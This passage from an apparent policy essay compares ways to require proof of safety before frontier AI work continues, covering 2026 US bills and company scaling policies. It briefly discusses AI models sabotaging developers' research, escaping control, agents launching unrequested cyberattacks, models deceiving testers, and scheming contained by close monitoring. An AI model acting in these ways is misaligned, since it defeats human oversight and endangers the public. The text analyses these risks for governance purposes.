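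Kaivanto's model also has a middle range, in which the regulator should wait and monitor. One way to do so is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial kept limited in length and scale so that a mistake can't do too much harm. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for specific applications of AI, but not for the general-purpose models behind them.

### When nobody knows the odds

These calculations need an estimate of how many models are dangerous, and for catastrophic harm nobody has a reliable one. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. One response is the maximin rule, which picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. An essay published by Lawfare, a website on law and security, calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits this approach.

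The maximin rule favors the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to leave people worse off, but found it attractive under certain conditions, including that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, warned that eliminating the worst case can be costly, can remove large benefits or possible "miracles", and can create uncertain risks of its own. A halt would create such a risk if it left the lead in AI to a less careful developer.

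A regulator can still use the illustration to work out how common dangerous models must be for reversal to be worthwhile. If one dangerous model did as much harm as a million wrongful halts, the threshold would be about 2.3 models in a million. With stakes that high, the exact share hardly matters, and the case for reversal depends on whether reviewers can keep out more dangerous models than the tests do. The same arithmetic would justify halting almost anything for which someone could imagine a large enough disaster, which is a good reason to require first that the danger be plausible. The calculation should also include the benefits lost when models are halted. If some of those models would have led to cures for major diseases, a wrongful halt would do far more harm. If that lowered the ratio from a million to a thousand, reversal would be worthwhile only if more than about 2.3 models in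 a thousand were dangerous.

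## Choosing which work stops without approval

A legislature that puts the burden of proof on developers must also decide which steps need a reviewer's approval. It could require approval before a training run, at intervals during the run, before the company's own staff use the model, or before outsiders get access. Earlier approval can prevent more kinds of harm, but the reviewer has less evidence because the finished model can't be tested yet.

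### What approval at each stage can prevent

For each of five dangers, the table gives the last approval that would still come in time.

| Danger | Last approval that comes in time |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy the parameters while training is under way | Before training |
| The model breaks into other computers during training | During training, if warning signs appear early enough |
| The model sabotages its developer's work, or helps staff build a more dangerous successor | Before internal use |
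| A customer uses the model to make a weapon | Before release |
| Someone adds tools or further training that make a released model more dangerous | None of the four |

Before training, a reviewer can judge only a plan, which can describe the size of the run, the data, the security of the computers, the planned tests and the results that would make the developer stop. A reviewer can assess security quite well at this stage, since good security doesn't depend on knowing what the model will be able to do. The model's abilities are much harder to judge. Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a larger model will predict text, but not which skills it will gain. A reviewer who demanded strong evidence about those skills would probably have to refuse every ambitious run. Approval before training therefore makes most sense as a check on security and containment, with a second decision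 once there is a model to test.

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. By examining a checkpoint, testers may find a dangerous skill while it is still developing, but they can't find one that only later training will bring out. Pausing training for reviews is also expensive, because it can leave thousands of chips idle. If a 100-day run stops for four reviews of five days each, it takes 20 days longer. The developer could keep training while reviewers study the latest checkpoint, but by the time they finish, the model will be five days of training ahead of that checkpoint. A rule that allows this should limit how far training may go beyond the last approved checkpoint.

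Internal use can be risky because staff may let the model work on its own successor. Requiring approval before internal use is the last chance to prevent the model from sabotaging that work. But the rule can't forbid all internal use, because testers have to run a model to gather evidence about it. The rule could let staff study the model on isolated computers and require approval before the model gets access to the company's main systems.

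Reviewers have the best evidence just before release, when they can test the finished model with its safeguards. But a rule that applies only at release has the same gap as the 1938 drug law. A developer could keep its strongest model for its own research and never need approval. If the developer does seek approval, it has already paid for the training and may be losing customers to a rival, so this is also when reviewers will face the most pressure to approve the model.

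Some dangers appear only after release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would address this by requiring a new assessment of catastrophic risk for a "substantial modification", such as a new feature or a new way for customers to retrain the model. An approval rule could similarly make an approval lapse when the developer substantially modifies the model.

A legislature could also act before any training run is planned, by restricting data centres. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Data centres are easy to find, but they also run harmless AI services, and developers could still train dangerous models in existing ones.

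### Bills that stop a model on proof of danger

Most of the proposals before Congress in 2026 would let work continue until an official acts against it. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose main sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties increase with the developer's size:

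- Any developer of such a model must report serious safety incidents, and must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework. This has to explain how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally.
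- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verifier.

The verifier assesses whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gave help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

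A poor assessment does not stop the model by itself. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the stop comes from an emergency order by the commerce secretary:

1. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
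3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to court.

An emergency order can cover development, internal use or release. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations are crimes. The maximum penalty for breaching the reporting and verification duties is $1 million per violation per day.

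If a final order directly follows a provisional one, the developer has to stop work for at most 135 days. Work can then resume unless the secretary makes a new finding, whereas under the 1962 drug law a halt continues if officials do not act.

The trigger may be easier to meet than the word "imminent" suggests. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, the secretary could argue that only the chance has to be present now, and the disaster could be years away. That reading would let the secretary act against a model that has not hurt anyone and is not about to. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

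The size rules leave a gap for companies that spend heavily but sell little. A developer that had spent $15 billion on AI and earned less than $50 million would need neither a framework nor a verifier, because both requirements apply only to developers with high spending and high revenue. A company that builds a very capable model and uses it only for its own research could fall into this gap. The secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have fewer ways to learn that one was needed.

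A June draft of Trahan's bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called it the least prescriptive of the three serious frontier AI bills under consideration in early December, and noted that none of the three overrides stronger state laws.

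Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make it even harder to stop a model. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The model would stay in use while the judge decided, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a part that would have overridden some state laws.

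The company had proposed something stricter in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes that framework as a testing regime modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. A failed test is a much easier trigger to apply than an imminent catastrophe, because an official doesn't have to convince a judge that the catastrophe is coming. OpenAI's own framework, published eight days before the company's, had an evaluator that could not block a release.

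The FRONTIER Act's provisional order seems better than requiring a court hearing before anything stops, since it allows a quick stop and still makes the secretary defend it. The argument for involving a judge is reasonable, because an official who can halt a product worth billions could use that power to punish a company for its politics or to favour a rival. But a prior hearing takes time, and a model that is helping someone build a weapon may do its damage within days.

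Senate majority leader John Thune and senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, negotiated a third version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its terms as of mid-September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

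Unlike Anthropic's draft, this makes the developer bear the consequences of delay instead of the public. If the government blocks a release and the company sues, the model normally stays off the market during the case. The negotiators had not published a text, so the extent of the government's power, the burden of proof in court and the penalties were still open. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

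### Compulsory tests with no pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, which might include the code, training data and model parameters. Nobody could deploy such a model without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

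The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. The bill halts a developer that withholds evidence, but it sets no pass mark, so a developer that has cooperated may release its model even if the tests show danger.

The bill may not require developers to wait for test results before releasing a model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market. The text requires developers to participate and to supply materials on request, but it sets no deadline for the department's report and doesn't expressly require them to delay release until the report arrives. A company could release a model while the tests were still running and argue that it was complying.

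The ban on deployment also does not cover internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer". The duty to take part starts earlier, as soon as someone takes steps to begin a training run for a commercial model. The department could therefore ask for information long before release and fine a company that refused.

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the programme to give Congress evidence for a permanent law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend an oversight system, including standards and licensing requirements, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Since there is no agreed test for safety, it makes some sense to collect results before deciding what counts as a pass, but dangerous models could go on sale in the meantime.

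In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote. They pointed to incidents in which groups of AI agents had hacked websites and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation with burdensome rules, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on industrial security, had earlier made a more specific criticism in its *Review* (2025). It argued that the bill regulates in practice, though it grants no formal power to regulate, and that the programme would certainly grow into active regulation. The sponsors would be unlikely to dispute the second point, since they ask the department to propose such regulation.

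### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closer to a default-halt rule. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the act would create a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator is unconvinced or hasn't decided, the model stays unreleased. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the tests. The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which had grown from an outline into a discussion draft by December, would also place a regulator in that department and let the government block dangerous models.

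Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice. Such an informal system can halt a release quickly, but developers don't know in advance what they have to show. A statute could specify what evidence is enough and how long the regulator may take.

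### A pause first, then charters

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would go furthest. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department.

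Roll Call reported that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department's rules would have to specify whether a developer could start a training run after submitting a plan or, more strictly, would have to wait until the plan was accepted. The bill puts the burden of proof on developers but leaves officials to set the standard of proof in the rules.

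A developer with excellent evidence of safety could use it to win approval under the charter system but not during the pause, because work resumes only when the department is ready. The pause would therefore stop models whether or not they are safe. Strictly speaking, it is a moratorium, and the default-halt rule begins when it ends.

The pause has no end date, and its length would depend on how fast the government could hire. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling them and approving weak rules. Congress could reduce both problems by setting a deadline for the rules and a minimum standard they must meet.

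The penalties are the harshest in any of the bills. They include up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to the Associated Press article *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also lists a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a technology news site, explains as forced dissolution. The summary compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

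Separately, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, even if a developer had evidence that it was safe. The sponsors' first summary, from early September, defined superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered models already on sale. The bill as introduced instead covers systems that outperform people in most domains, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

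Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. If these traits led only to closer review, a developer could keep its model by showing that its safeguards controlled the trait, which an automatic ban would not allow. Testers have already seen models deceive people, so an automatic ban might cover many existing systems.

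Sanders mainly argued that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not be allowed to make their systems more advanced. Casar objected to letting companies choose their own level of risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Some employees of AI companies also backed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

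Some who share these worries think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would take effect without them. Trump calls AI a race that the United States is winning and intends to keep winning.

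An immediate pause, unlike the other bills, would prevent developers from rushing to finish their largest training runs before approval becomes compulsory. They would have a strong reason to do so if Congress gave them a year's notice. But the pause might also stop work that would help people write good rules, because researchers often need to train or modify large models to find out whether a safeguard works. An exception for supervised safety research would keep more of the option value that makes a halt worthwhile.

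### The proposals side by side

The table runs from the proposal that makes it hardest to stop work to the one that makes it hardest to continue.

| Proposal | Work it can stop | If officials do nothing | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Models that a court agrees to block | Work goes on | The government must show a judge an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Development, internal use and release | Work goes on, and existing orders expire | The commerce secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk and justify the order at a hearing |
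| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Release | Release goes ahead | The government must judge the model unsafe, and the company can sue |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release | A developer that has cooperated can release | The developer must join the tests and hand over materials, but need not show safety |
| MONITOR Act | Release | No release | The developer must win approval |
| Sanders–Casar, after the pause | Building, selling and release | No charter and no release | The developer must satisfy the new department's rules |
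| Sanders–Casar, during the pause | Development of advanced systems | The pause continues | No evidence from a developer can end it |

A proposal lower in the table isn't stricter about every danger. The MONITOR Act would be much better than the FRONTIER Act at keeping a model whose safety is in doubt away from the public. But its rule on release would not apply if a company used a dangerous model only for its own research, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary order the company to stop. A law could combine the two by requiring approval before release and giving officials emergency powers over earlier stages. Internal use would still be allowed until officials identified a danger, so anyone who worries mainly about AI systems building their own successors should want approval required at that stage as well.

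Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and those still pending will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, although it would still need Trump's signature. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

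Sanders has renewed his call for a pause since the election. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. Every proposal in the table would count as a guardrail, so the poll is little evidence of how many people would support stopping a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

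## What companies have promised to show before continuing

None of these bills is in force, so a developer's own safety policy is often the only written rule on when it must delay its next model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that makes some work depend on an argument that the work is safe. But each company judges its own argument, and each policy leaves room to go ahead if competitors do.

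### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring its staff to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below the dangerous thresholds, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Before the 2026 rewrite, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was that far below the thresholds or the company had added the stronger safeguards. A model with inconclusive results and ordinary safeguards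 met neither condition, so for about 16 months Anthropic had something close to a default-halt rule on paper, with itself as the reviewer. It described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0 dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations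 that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an insider's personal views, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions stated that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Those versions still required the company to revise the policy publicly before going ahead without the safeguards, whereas now it can often go ahead without a revision.

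### What the current policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, recommends that developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. Ideally, third parties would decide which arguments are good enough. This comes close to a rule that would halt development across the industry by default. Anthropic commits to following the recommendation itself only in certain situations, and mostly for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

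| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument for safety, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety | To delay until it at least matches their precautions |
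| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | To "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer |

The situation people worry about most, a close race against a careless competitor, falls in the last row. The first two rows also require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. When that evidence is inconclusive, the promise to delay doesn't apply. Doubt about competitors therefore leaves Anthropic free to continue, much as doubt about a model's danger leaves a developer free to continue under a danger-triggered rule.

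Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, only if the decision relies heavily on what the company calls marginal risk. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Such an argument could justify releasing a model that no one thinks is safe.

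The assessments don't always come before a model is used, either. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months. When it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and its policy doesn't require staff to stop using the model in the meantime.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026, when it published a companion document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

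Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as in the coordinated pausing scheme, the developer has to argue for safety only after a finding of dangerous capability. The previous version ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). It is harder to tell what would fail the new version's test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, complained that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework committed OpenAI to little.

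OpenAI can also "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. The company promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, because Anthropic promises to delay only if there is good evidence that its competitors are behind or careful.

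Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the September 2025 revision, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case before its external launch, and an internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate. The revision extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. As at OpenAI, a model whose tests show nothing alarming needs no safety case. Google DeepMind, too, has presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopts them may depend on what other developers do.

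### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's policy was tested in practice in November 2026. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the rate of progress doubles, provided that the doubling plausibly comes largely from AI doing the research and looks likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in computing power and efficiency combined, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

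Anthropic can count a doubling that it observes or one that it expects. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. In the first, from October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

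That history is a good reason to act on forecasts, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and the filing didn't specify the future models, the expected speed-up or the date.

Even with measurements, it might have been unclear whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an implied speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the August report, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it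 by then.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review. It also calls for an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that outperforms outside bounty hunters. That method was already complete in October, according to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. At the time of the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

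It is also unclear whether the promises to delay now apply. They depend on Anthropic having a highly capable model or being about to have one. The day before the filing, the company reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The report and the filing can both be true, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But a threshold that a company can cross without any of its models crossing it is a poor trigger for a rule about models. A legislature that wanted to use a similar threshold would have to specify which work stops when a developer crosses it.

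### What Amodei's essays promise and ask for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of employees. The other two steps he proposed were coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide.

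Critics doubted that Anthropic would bear much of the burden. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing as meaning that the company would not pace development on its own beyond the evaluators.

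Anthropic went somewhat further a month later. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, added that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

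*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. It estimates a larger effect for the 14-day wait, which would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but it is plausible that the wait matters more, since it slows the automation that speeds up progress. Neither measure is a default halt, because the wait ends after 14 days whatever anyone has learned about the model, and Anthropic alone decides whether January's progress is good enough.

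In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require much more of developers than he promised Anthropic would do. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed testers would have to test the model. A waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. In passages that Lifland quotes, the government could also block releases, training and internal use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". That goes well beyond Anthropic's October draft bill, which left the decision to a court.

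Amodei's proposals don't settle whether the government must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe, so a bill based on his essay could require either. If the government has to find an unacceptable risk before it blocks a model, the rule is danger-triggered. But Amodei also wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Ortutay quotes him. If the developer has to demonstrate those improvements, the rule is default-halt for the most capable models.

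He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop". This promise applies if the company becomes convinced of danger, but not if it can't tell whether AI is safe. Lifland disagreed about the pause. He would halt AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement, and resume, slowly, only if negotiations failed.

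### Greenblatt's forecast

In early 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted that companies would probably proceed without showing that their most powerful systems were safe. He had in mind a demanding safety case, perhaps one showing that a company's total chance of ever causing an existential catastrophe was below 0.25 per cent. If a company built AI within four years that outperformed top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, he put its chance of making such a case at less than 20 per cent.

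One obstacle was security, since the company would have to protect its model from the best hackers of the most capable states. Another was scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Even if all the evidence were favourable, Greenblatt thought he might still see about a 3 per cent chance that the model was scheming. To reduce the risk to 0.25 per cent, the company would have to cut it about a further twelvefold, for example by monitoring the model so closely that it could do little harm even if it tried. He thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that a tenfold cut of this kind would be impractical.

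He also doubted that any company would stop by itself if it failed to make the case, because a pause might have to last many years and the company would lose its place at the frontier. In many circumstances he didn't want the more responsible companies to pause, since they could use their models to reduce the dangers from others. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped its commitment a year later.

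The forecast about safety cases is still open, because nobody has built AI that powerful and the four years run until early 2029. The evidence so far supports him. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has the form of a safety case, with numbered claims and supporting sub-claims. But one of its main claims is only that catastrophic harm from a hidden, pervasive flaw in a model's aims is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also argues that such a flaw is very unlikely, so the combined risk could still be low, but wording this vague can't show that it is below 0.25 per cent.

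The six-week delay fits Greenblatt's prediction that competition would allow only short ones. Investors didn't treat it as ruinous, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is little evidence of how they would react to a delay of several years. Greenblatt's account of the politics is less accurate now. He saw almost no public interest among companies in slowing down together, but by September 2026 the heads of several leading developers had endorsed pacing. When he predicted that companies would carry on without a convincing case, he assumed that nobody would impose a pause on all of them. A law or an international agreement that did so would remove his main reason for expecting them to continue.

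## Setting the acceptable risk and the required confidence

A law that makes developers prove safety has to define adequate proof more precisely than the companies' own policies do. It has to set both a threshold for acceptable risk and a standard of proof. For example, a law could require 95 per cent confidence that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 1,000 people.

The acceptable risk and the required confidence are both probabilities, so they are easy to confuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares them to a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and 95 per cent of past forecasts of sun were right. The prediction is about the weather, while the 95 per cent is about how far to trust the forecaster. Likewise, a developer can make a very strong claim, such as that its model adds no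 risk of cyberattacks, but a reviewer will have little confidence in it. The developer can better support a weaker claim, such as that losses above a certain sum have a certain small probability.

If a law sets a risk threshold but no required confidence, a reviewer could accept the developer's best guess. If it sets only the confidence, the developer can choose a claim that is easy to prove.

### A number set by the regulator

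*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nuclear regulators use similar limits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the French limit is ten times stricter.

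Several people have suggested numerical risk thresholds for AI. The example thresholds in *Affirmative safety* had no unit of time, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a developer must show that its system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, suggested a still lower acceptable risk of human extinction in December 2025 pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He thought people would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year, comparable to the risk from asteroids, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He said leading experts and AI executives gave estimates of around 25 per cent.

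A law would probably need separate limits for different harms, and someone would have to add up the risks those limits allow. A developer could meet all eight of the example thresholds in *Affirmative safety* and still have up to a 1 in 450 chance of causing at least one of the harms. Most of that risk comes from two thresholds of 1 in 1,000, for economic shock and concentration of power. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no settled method for combining such different risks, or for deciding whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

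Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk limit. Setting it in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle decisions alone, and they worry that a limit would tempt developers to produce low estimates. They recommend using the limit to work out which capabilities need which safeguards, then basing decisions mainly on capabilities, which are easier to test.

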